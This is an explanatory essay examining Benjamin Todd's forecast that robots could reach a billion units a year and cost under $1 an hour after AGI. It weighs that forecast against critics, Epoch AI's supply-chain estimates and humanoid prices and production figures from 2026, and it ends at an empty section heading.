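# Benjamin Todd on how quickly robots could scale up after AGI

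## Todd's question and the condition it rests on

*How quickly could robots scale up?* is a short essay by Benjamin Todd on how fast robots could become a large part of the workforce once they can do people's physical jobs. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and writes about AI and its economic effects. He published the essay in his Substack newsletter on 12 January 2025, and 80,000 Hours reposted it with a note that he wrote it in a personal capacity. He concludes that a robot could eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and that converted car factories might produce about a billion robots a year within five years, though he adds that it could take much longer.

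Todd stresses that his numbers describe a world where robots "can truly substitute for human jobs". If they turn out clumsy instead, he expects less demand for them. He thought the robots of early 2025 barely had "the dexterity of a toddler", and he gives no date by which robots will be good enough. A reader could therefore accept every figure in the essay and still think such robots are forty years away.

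The robots are humanoid, meaning roughly the shape and size of a person and suited to places built for people, though Todd isn't sure they will keep that shape. His figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, meant to be right to within a factor of about ten. An estimate of a billion robots a year would still be good if the true number were 200 million or five billion. Forecasts of this kind also use doubling times. Epoch AI, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, output would quadruple in a year, to about 64,000 in 2026.

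Todd's condition is about robots, not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. His essay can serve as a guide to the years after AGI only if AGI would lead to capable robots fairly soon.

### Shulman and the car industry

Todd has told readers that the essay contains little new for anyone who has followed Carl Shulman for years. Shulman is a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He made the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The two first supposed that AI was doing AI research and had pulled well ahead of human scientists. Patel then asked how this would affect the physical world, given that existing robots may lack the dexterity for most labour.

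Shulman answered by considering which parts of the human body would be scarce. Brains would be abundant, and wheels can often replace legs. Hands are the expensive part, but he thinks this is partly because manufacturers make so few of them, which is partly because nobody has software that can use a good hand well. Once that software exists, longer production runs become worthwhile.

Shulman then considered how many robots industry could build. The industrial robot business was making hundreds of thousands of machines a year, with some of the better ones costing around $50,000, and its total revenue was in the tens of billions of dollars. Car makers were producing over 60 million vehicles a year on revenue of more than two trillion dollars. In the Second World War, American industry converted to military production over several years without help from AI. Shulman said that if car plants were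 converted and kept producing the same mass of machinery, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

The argument depends mostly on the step from kilograms of car to kilograms of robot, which is rough. Shulman granted that high-end robots are worth somewhat more per kilogram than cars, but he expected the savings on skilled wages to help make up the difference.

He also thought people would build the first robots, under AI direction. A worker with a phone and a headset could follow instructions from a system that understands every stage of the job. Even in a factory, he argued, workers spend much of their time looking and deciding, and only a limited share on the movements themselves. After that first phase, he expected the whole system of robots, computers and factories to double in less than a year. Todd kept the conversion of car plants and the comparison by weight, but was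 more cautious about the speed.

But Shulman's reply to Patel on dexterity mostly assumes that very good control software has already arrived. It would take a separate argument to show that this software would arrive and that there would be robot bodies fit for it to control.

### Would AGI bring capable robots?

In a 2026 essay, the fifth in a series on automating physical labour, Damon Binder counts a system as AGI if it can do essentially all remote work. People already run factories, fly drones, steer robots and perform surgery remotely, so an AI that can do everything a remote worker does can do those things too.

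That looks a little like settling the question by definition, and Binder recognizes that AGI could instead be defined to include programming and paperwork but not operating machines. Binder answers that remote work as a whole already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move, and learning on the job. People use these skills to learn to operate a new machine, and they become passable within hours and proficient within months.

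Quick, delicate handwork is the hardest case because it needs corrections many times a second, and the largest AI models are too slow to provide them. Robotics companies already address this by pairing a slow model for planning with a fast one for moving the fingers. Binder adds that most hand skills are made up of actions lasting only a second or two, such as a grasp or a small adjustment, so AI could practise them an enormous number of times with a fleet of robot arms or in a simulator.

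To estimate how much work needs hands, Binder first used US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to sketch an economy whose only purpose is to build more of itself. That economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry, and leaves out waiters, teachers and doctors. Binder then split the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US database of what workers do, and weighted each task by the number of people who perform it.

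More than half of the work was classed as either unnecessary or something a remote worker could do. Another 6% is operating machines such as cars and cranes, which an AI could control if someone added sensors. About 8% is perception, such as reading a gauge or inspecting a part. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. Of this manual work, half is in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a machine, and 32% is outdoor field work. The other 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially hard to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

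For the manual third, Binder relies heavily on teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from elsewhere. If a person can get a job done through a robot's body, the body must be good enough, and only the controller is missing. In a *Wall Street Journal* test of NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset got the robot to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Researchers also record teleoperated robots to collect training data. These recordings cover a wide range of household and tabletop jobs, and most of the robots in them have grippers far simpler than a hand.

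This is a clever use of the evidence, and it is sound for light chores. But Binder found few recordings of robots using tools or applying much force. Binder also did not grade the construction tasks individually, and instead argued that the work is coarse and that the machine supplies the strength. The case for heavy field work therefore rests more on engineering judgement than on demonstrations.

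Binder guesses that machines couldn't do a few percent of tasks if everything had to be automated today. These are mainly work done by feel where nobody can see, such as fitting a fastener inside a cabinet, and routing floppy things such as a car's wiring. Leaving even these few tasks undone can stop a production line, since a car can't leave the plant without its wiring. So the conclusion depends on people staying on to do the leftover jobs. Binder thinks enough people would be available, because if machines cut the human labour needed for each construction project to a tenth, the existing workforce could support ten times as much building.

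### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, has been building robots for three decades, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Fortune*. He thinks the humanoid companies are wasting their investors' money. Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robots lack and that their makers mostly aren't trying to give them.

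As one piece of evidence, Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long. Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

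The companies plan to have a neural network learn dexterity from large amounts of data, much as networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write. Brooks replies that all three successes began with signals people already knew how to capture and store. Speech systems process sound with methods that grew out of telephone engineering, image systems borrow part of their structure from the visual cortex, and language models start from writing, but nobody has an equivalent for touch. Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known humanoid makers, were planning to train largely on video of people at work, which doesn't record the forces involved. He concludes that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and that a humanoid able to do any manual job "within decades" is "pure fantasy thinking".

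Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but calls the point largely academic. Most tasks can be done in mittens, if slowly. People who use split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and almost no feeling, farm, weld and work in construction. A robot also doesn't need to grip a welding torch if an engineer can bolt the torch to its arm. Even the match videos partly support Binder, since the woman did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long but worked around the clock would do about six hours of human work a day. But Brooks told a commenter that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all, so his complaint isn't about speed.

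Brooks and Binder are partly arguing about different machines. Brooks is criticizing humanoids meant to take over a job without any changes to the work, and he argues against today's robots and training methods. When another commenter mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job, Brooks replied that people without arms also live good lives but can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work, and that humanoid companies promise no restructuring will be needed. Binder is happy to restructure the work, using connectors shaped for a machine and parts that pins guide into place.

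Todd's estimate is closer to the version Brooks attacks. In it, a robot replaces a worker in an existing job, so demand appears as soon as the robot is good enough. If Binder is right only when workplaces are redesigned, some of that demand won't appear until they are.

### What robots can do in late 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed how well robots perform fourteen tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. Robots were picking varied items in real warehouses with over 99% reliability, but they were nowhere near assembling flat-pack furniture or cooking a simple meal from start to finish. On most tasks they were three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain considered the main obstacle to be transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining.

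Some of their findings are in tension with Brooks's essay, which listed fifteen everyday tasks, set by his colleague Benjie Holson, as examples of what humanoids could not do. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing most of them with cameras and simple grippers, although Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at only about 52%. They also report that the battery maker CATL has humanoids plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, at a claimed 99% reliability and human speed. That is one job in one kind of factory, but it needs more than minimal dexterity.

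The best recent evidence on transfer comes from Figure. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work in them "without any new training". The robots had already trained on all three chores (tidying toys, making beds and folding towels) in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a version that had not first learned from the company's large dataset of human behaviour. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻.

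A sixfold gain from human data is more than Brooks's argument would suggest. But the chores are forgiving. Holson had already pointed out, in a passage Brooks quotes, that a robot with no feeling in its fingers can fold towels by opening and closing its hand and watching the result. And a robot that fails at 44% of its chores can't yet replace a person.

Robots are taking on commercial work one task at a time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. This is the kind of work in Binder's 6%. Another customer, Almond, has a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers that go into robots of the same model, after four days of software work. For each new job, developers still collect demonstrations, train the model, watch it fail and collect more.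 No robot on sale has an AGI of the kind Binder describes, which would make much of that labour unnecessary.

Robot hands remain difficult even for the companies that build them best. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". According to the magazine, hands that fit everything into human proportions are fragile or expensive, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations. Boston Dynamics has settled on three fingers and a thumb for its Atlas humanoid. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) describes the new hand as able to use drills and grinders. The humanoid demonstrations Binder reviewed did not include this sort of forceful tool work.

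## What a robot would cost, and how many would be wanted

By Todd's estimate, humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each in early 2025, when manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 a year. To work out how cheap they could become, he uses a learning rate, which is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the learning rate is r, then:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

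The cost of solar power has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production. Todd found estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries, so he took 20% as a reasonable middle. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about 10.7% of its starting level (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). The $100,000 robot would then cost about $10,700, which Todd rounds to $10,000, roughly the cost of making a car.

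The result depends heavily on the rate. Ten doublings bring the cost down to about $60,000 at a 5% rate, but to about $600 at 40%. That hundredfold range is wide even for an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 20% rate is a guess based on other products, not a rate measured for humanoids.

Todd also counts yearly output, which rises a thousandfold from 10,000 to 10 million, whereas learning curves depend on all the units ever made. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use cumulative production in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They assume that manufacturers had already built 100,000 humanoids and would eventually build 100,000 times as many. That is 16.6 doublings, enough to cut the cost by 97.5%, to about $2,500.

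Their starting point implies a smaller fall in cost in Todd's first step. If yearly output doubled every year until it reached 10 million, manufacturers would have built about 20 million robots in total. That is fewer than eight doublings from 100,000, and would bring the cost of a robot to about $18,000. But 100,000 was probably too high. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that only about 5,000 humanoids existed at the start of that year. Reaching 20 million from there would take 12 doublings and bring the cost to about $7,000. So the mismatch matters much less than the choice of learning rate.

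A more serious worry is that building more robots may not make them much cheaper. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car, such as motors, batteries and sensors. Factories already make many of these in huge quantities. Binder expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars even if humanoids are built in the same numbers as cars.

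Todd thinks a humanoid robot could eventually cost much less. It needs only about 10% of the materials in a car, so it might cost a tenth as much, or $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control stay difficult to make. At that price, an 80 kg robot would cost $25 per kilogram, nearly four times as much as a 1,500 kg car that sells for $10,000, or about $7 per kilogram.

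A commenter on Todd's newsletter thought cars were the wrong comparison, and suggested surgical robots and the chambers used in chipmaking, which cost around $3 million. Those are specialized machines made in small numbers, so comparing humanoids to them probably overestimates the cost. Still, the comment shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison. The $2,000 figure is based on little more than weight, and I trust it much less than the $10,000 one.

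### The cost per hour

A robot that runs nonstop for three years works about 26,000 hours. Todd spreads the purchase price over those hours and adds maintenance at 33% of the price per year, which roughly doubles the hardware cost. For electricity, he uses the 0.3 kilowatts that Tesla's Optimus humanoid draws, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
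| Purchase price over three years | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI, after six years of falling costs | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.20 |

At first, though, AI would cost far more than everything else combined. Todd estimates that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text a minute. He multiplies this by ten to allow for video and for checking the work, which gives 180,000 tokens an hour. At the prices of o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model, an hour's tokens cost about $10. He assumes the cost falls by two-thirds each year, so it would be about 37 cents after three years and just over a cent after six.

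Costs have probably been falling faster than that. Todd's threefold rate matches estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient, which is different from how quickly the cost of running a model falls. In the notes to a later essay, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he writes that the cost per token has fallen much faster than threefold a year, though some of the drop could come from AI companies accepting lower profits. He adds that the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run often grows more than tenfold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, $10 an hour would become one cent an hour in three years.

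But these are falls in the cost of a fixed level of ability, and o1 could not do a manual worker's job. If the first AI that can do that job costs $50 an hour, the decline starts from $50. In the essay's main text, Todd puts the cost of running an AI chip at about $2 an hour, so a robot that needed a whole chip would cost nearly $3 an hour in total. Binder expects any period of high AI costs to be short, because an AGI that cost as much as a human worker's wages when it arrived would cost a fraction of that within a year.

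### The dispute over maintenance

Todd also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *Once robots can do physical jobs*. One commenter described flights to Monterrey, Mexico, full of technicians going to service factory machines, and complained that Todd had left out the cost of servicing robots. Todd replied that robots only had to last three years, and that after a big scale-up there would be as many repair shops for robots as for cars. He guessed that maintaining a car for a year costs less than 10% of its price.

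The reply was that cars spend most of their time parked. The average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, but a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million in that time, 22 times as many. If maintenance costs rise in proportion, they would come to 220% of the purchase price a year. For a $10,000 robot that is $2.51 an hour, which raises the total from 80 cents to about $2.90. The $2,000 robot would cost about 60 cents an hour.

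Todd accepted that his hardware costs "could be off by a factor of 2x". The essay now includes a maintenance charge that roughly doubles them, so he seems to have made the correction. He was probably right not to set the charge as high as 220%. At that rate, if a robot ran for more than about five months without repairs, its owner would save money by replacing it instead of maintaining it.

A percentage of the purchase price may be the wrong way to estimate repair costs anyway, since much of the bill is for labour and transport. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whose list of everyday tasks Brooks used, assumes in his newsletter, General Robots, that a robot working one shift a day needs service twice a year. Each service costs about $1,000 for shipping and a technician. A robot running around the clock would need about seven services a year, or 80 cents an hour. The yearly total is 12% of the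 price of the $60,000 robot Holson had in mind, but 70% of the price of a $10,000 one. Todd's cheaper robot would then cost more to service each year than to replace, unless repairs also became much cheaper.

Holson's full calculation is a useful check on Todd's because it describes a business that might operate soon. His $60,000 robot costs $26,000 a year, including support and human supervision, and works one shift in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. If it worked as well as that person, it would save about $75,000 a year. But Holson assumes that it is a third as fast and sits idle 15% of the time because it can't switch between tasks, so its work is worth only $21,000 a year and it loses money.

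Todd's robot would still be worth using with the same speed penalty. At 80 cents an hour, it would do an hour of human work for $2.40 if it took three times as long as a person. Its advantage comes from a much lower price and from working all day and night, which present humanoids can't do without frequent charging or fresh batteries. 1X's NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). If a robot spent a third of each day charging, its purchase price per working hour would rise by half.

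### What humanoids sell for in late 2026

Some humanoids already cost much less than Todd's $100,000, although many of the cheapest are small. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. In June 2026 it cut the starting price of another model, the R1, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026).

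Full-size robots cost more. Unitree lists its H2, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kg, at $29,900, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The basic version of EngineAI's T800, which is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 75 kg, starts at 180,000 yuan ($25,000), according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'*. 1X offers NEO, about 1.68 metres tall, for $20,000.

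Other well-known prices are only targets. Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for Optimus. The startup Tuesday Labs projects the same price for Voxel, a home robot that still needs a major hardware redesign and won't reach American customers until 2028 or later.

At the expensive end, Edwards (2026) reports in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that one leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. Edwards, chief technology officer of the warehouse robotics company Plus One Robotics, says the cheaper Chinese humanoids can do less. American buyers may also be unable to get them, because the US communications regulator has moved to ban their import on national security grounds.

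Prices also include profit, so they can overstate what a robot costs to make. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* gives a gross margin of 62.9% for the same period, so production costs were 37.1% of the price, or about 62,000 yuan ($9,000) per robot.

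So one company was already making humanoids for less than the $10,000 Todd expected after ten doublings. This gives his estimate some support but doesn't confirm it, because these robots can't yet do the jobs he has in mind. Stronger arms, better hands and parts that survive constant use would add to the cost.

Unitree's falling prices don't reveal a learning rate either. Zheng (2026) reports in *宇树科技 IPO路演* that the gross margin on its humanoids fell from 87.67% in 2023 to 63.18% in 2025. Production costs rose from about 12% of the price to about 37%, so the price could have dropped by two-thirds without the robots becoming cheaper to make. Over the same period, Unitree also introduced the G1, which is smaller and cheaper to make than the full-size H1 it had mainly sold before.

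### A billion robots a year

If robots could do people's jobs for under $1 an hour, Todd expects demand to quickly reach about a billion robots a year. Billions of people do physical work, and he thinks robots would cost 10 to 100 times less than human workers in rich countries. Robots could also do work that is too boring or dangerous for people. The saving would be smaller in poor countries, where many manual workers live.

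If each robot lasts three years, sales of a billion a year would sustain a fleet of three billion. Working around the clock at human speed, they would do as much work as about 12 billion people with 40-hour weeks, more than the world's population. At a third of human speed, they would match about four billion workers. So robots as good as Todd imagines would have to do new work as well as replace existing workers.

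Todd thinks there could eventually be several robots per person, even if human labour remained an important bottleneck. Perhaps most would work in mining, construction and factories. Reaching that number might require building about ten billion robots a year. He thinks the number could keep growing if AI could direct the robots without people. Not all of them would need to be humanoid. Edwards notes that in parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour, while specialized machines reach between 1,300 and nearly 3,000.

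Robots that are cheap to run may be expensive to buy at first. Todd told a LessWrong commenter that he expected initial profit margins of 90% to 99%, because a scarce machine that replaces a $30-an-hour worker can sell for far more than it costs to make. Early buyers would therefore save much less than the hourly estimates suggest, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to expand.

Todd also gives reasons why demand might stay lower. Robots may be clumsy, although this matters less in places such as warehouses, where some jobs don't need human dexterity. Institutions in some fields may also insist that robots outperform people, as they do with the safety of self-driving cars, which could hold demand down for several more years. Better algorithms would help with both problems. Todd's last concern is a public backlash that bans robots from many uses. Better algorithms wouldn't necessarily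 prevent this, and might even provoke it by making robots better at replacing people.

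## How fast factories and parts suppliers could raise output

Even if people wanted a billion robots a year, someone would have to build them. Like Shulman, Todd starts from the weight of machinery the car industry already produces. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. Todd assumes that a converted factory would produce half as much weight in robots as it did in cars:

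90 million × 1,500 kg ÷ 80 kg × 0.5 ≈ 850 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and guesses that the change could take less than five years. He seems to have added the 50% after commenters objected that a kilogram of robot takes more work to make than a kilogram of car. Another objection was that people would still want cars, so not every plant would convert. Todd replied that half the plants could still make half a billion robots, and that this difference barely matters in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

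Without the car plants, Todd expects a much slower rise. Tesla has more than doubled its car production within a single year many times, but even if robot production doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years. As a lower bound on growth, Todd uses the 30% a year that many large companies have sustained. At that rate, reaching a billion robots a year would take 44 years.

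In his later essay for 80,000 Hours, Todd widened the estimate for converted car plants to between 100 million and one billion robots a year. The new lower end is still higher than the number of cars the world now makes each year. He doesn't explain the wider range, and the footnote only cites his original essay and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note mostly about robots building more robots.

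### Growth in wartime

Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years requires output to grow tenfold every year. Like Shulman, Todd cites the precedent of American car companies switching to making planes and tanks during the Second World War.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario, took a quick look at the aircraft record after reading Todd's essay. His impression was that combat plane production grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that a similar effort, without help from superintelligence, could raise robot production to a billion a year in five years. But that guess assumes the early tenfold growth continues for all five years. If robot output grew tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled every year, reaching a billion a year would take 12 years. Todd broadly agreed with Kokotajlo's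 guess, but noted that five years of tenfold growth was a lot and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it.

Epoch AI collected growth rates for several demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in demand that push an industry to expand quickly. The last column below, calculated separately, shows how long 100,000-fold growth would take at the faster rate.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
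|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 7.5 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 7.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 11 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 18 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 22 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 41 |

None of these comes close to tenfold growth a year, but humanoid production was already growing quickly before any shock, and Epoch AI's method accounts for this. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the existing yearly growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. Epoch AI imagines a shock at the end of 2027, when manufacturers might be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year. The shock would raise that growth to between 3.5 and 5.5 times a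 year. After three years, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

If those rates continued, output would reach a billion robots a year five to seven years after the shock. This is the best historical support for Todd's timing, and it depends on the higher starting point. To reach a billion in five years, output has to grow 5.5-fold each year from 200,000 a year, instead of tenfold from the lower starting point. So the longer good robots take to arrive, the more slowly output can grow and still meet his five-year claim, as long as manufacturers keep building mediocre ones until then.

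But Epoch AI doesn't consider the current growth of humanoids a very reliable guide, because the industry is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. It considers four-legged robots a better guide, since companies already use them for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months.

It is also hard to say whether the comparison with war overstates how fast factories could raise output. A machine that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or rubber, so investors might put in more money than any wartime government did. But governments at war can order whole industries to change what they make, and Todd thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War.

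### Refitting the car plants

Carmakers could probably convert their factory buildings fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and cites a three-million-square-foot Ford plant in Louisville that switched to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Building a new factory in a Western country usually takes two years or more. Conversion saves little time in China, where Tesla began trial production in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground.

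Tesla is now doing a small version of what Todd had in mind. It stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May 2026. Workers removed the old assembly lines in 46 days, according to a Ukrainian news report, Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті*. By August, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, up from a few dozen in the second quarter, according to reporting by *The Information* cited in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

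Tesla's managers want to make more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week, or a million a year. Elon Musk said in October that most of the million-a-year line was in place but that it would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach full speed (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Full speed would be around 50 times the August rate. So far, the trouble has been with the product and its parts. Lambert describes fragile hands, parts that don't line up on the assembly line, and suppliers that can't maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla keeps most of the finished robots for testing, training and data collection.

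### Why weight may mislead

Much of a car's weight is in large, fairly simple pieces such as the body, while more of a robot's weight is in joints, which need motors, gears, sensors and careful adjustment. Todd's 50% figure allows for some of this difference, but he didn't base it on a measurement.

An estimate based on floor space is much lower than Todd's. Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, RoboFab, makes about 150 to 500 robots a year, and the company's target is 10,000. Epoch AI assumes that the factory will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot per year. At these rates, a converted car plant would produce about 0.9 robots for each car it used to make, while Todd expects more than nine.

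Neither Todd nor Epoch AI applies these figures to the whole car industry, but doing so gives about 80 million robots a year. At 0.1 cars per square foot, making 90 million cars a year takes 900 million square feet, and the same space would yield 0.09 robots per square foot. The result is a tenth of Todd's original estimate and a little below the bottom of his revised range.

The 80 million figure could easily be wrong too. It relies on a target for one small factory whose current output is 12 to 40 times lower than Epoch AI assumes. At today's density, all the world's car plants would make only 2 to 6 million robots a year. But Tesla's plan implies a much higher density. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making a million a year would take 11 million square feet, about twice the size of Tesla's Texas factory, and Tesla plans to make that many on one line at Fremont. If it succeeds, Todd's estimate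 will be much more plausible.

Factories can also learn to produce more in the space they have. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki studied records of American aircraft production in the Second World War and found that when the government ordered more planes, productivity rose on the production lines that got the orders. Most of the gains were in plants with the least spare capacity. This is some reason to expect robot factories running near capacity to exceed their planned output, though probably not by a factor of ten.

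Staffing the factories would be a large but plausible task. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. At the same ratio, making a billion a year would take about 2,000 factories and 4 to 12 million people to run them. Most of the jobs wouldn't need advanced skills, and workers could train while the factories were being built.

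### Gearboxes and other parts

A reader of Todd's newsletter argued that he was looking at the wrong bottleneck. Car plants depend on layers of suppliers that can fill a whole region, as they do around Volkswagen's base in Wolfsburg, and a shortage of one part can stop production. The reader thought that robots would need many more precise joints than a car, that each machine would take time to calibrate, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Todd had partly allowed for this in his essay, where he wrote that some input, such as a particular sensor, might limit production.

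In reply to a similar worry about joints, Todd agreed that someone should work out the conversion efficiency properly, but said lighter parts might make robots easier to build in some ways. Another participant doubted that the gap between cars and humanoids was large, since both use batteries, motors, chips and sensors and neither needs a clean room. Cars even need some expensive equipment that robots don't, such as the giant presses Tesla uses to cast car bodies.

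Epoch AI checked the supply of individual robot parts and found that reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force in a robot's joints, are much scarcer than the rest. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, a type that suits joints carrying heavy loads. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots a year. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, set the same limit, because the world makes about 2 million a year and each robot needs four.

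| Part | Humanoids a year from present supply | Increase needed for a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 2,000× |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2,000× |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 | 1,000× |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 800× |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1,250,000 | 800× |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 270× |
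| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 220× |

These limits assume that robot makers get the entire world supply. Tesla's million robots a year would take twice as many reducers as the world makes if each Optimus needed as many as Epoch AI's simple robot. Optimus probably needs more. Epoch AI estimates that the current design has about 50 actuators (motor units) per hand, and thinks that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Finger reducers are also much smaller, so existing production lines may not be able to make them.

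Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, though. Their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily. Epoch AI expects current plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. So the newsletter reader was probably right to look at the suppliers, but 20 years seems too pessimistic for the first few million robots. A billion would be much harder, because output of every part in the table would have to grow more than 200-fold.

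Lithium looks like less of a problem. Todd passed on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. Epoch AI estimates that factories make about 2 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of batteries a year. Todd puts Optimus's power use at 0.3 kilowatts, so a robot would need a 2.4 kWh battery to run for eight hours. A billion of those batteries would hold 2.4 billion kWh, so battery production would have to slightly more than double. The robots would need ten times today's battery production only if each carried about 20 kWh. Robots working day and night might wear out their batteries and need replacements, but converting car plants would also free up batteries that now go into electric cars.

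### What three years of expansion could achieve

Epoch AI combined the limits on factories and parts to estimate how many humanoids a year manufacturers could be making by the end of 2030, again assuming a demand shock at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of production at full speed. Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands.

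These estimates assume that money is no obstacle, that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and that robots don't help to build more robots. Todd expects help from both AI and robots, so Epoch AI's numbers don't directly test his full scenario. If output were 5 to 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030, AI and robots would have to help raise it another 100- to 200-fold in two years to meet his five-year schedule.

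Drones are much simpler machines, and workshops in Ukraine showed that drone production can grow without purpose-built factories. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025. Epoch AI still thinks it would be hard to make a billion a year by the end of 2030, but considers 100 to 200 million achievable.

### Production in 2026

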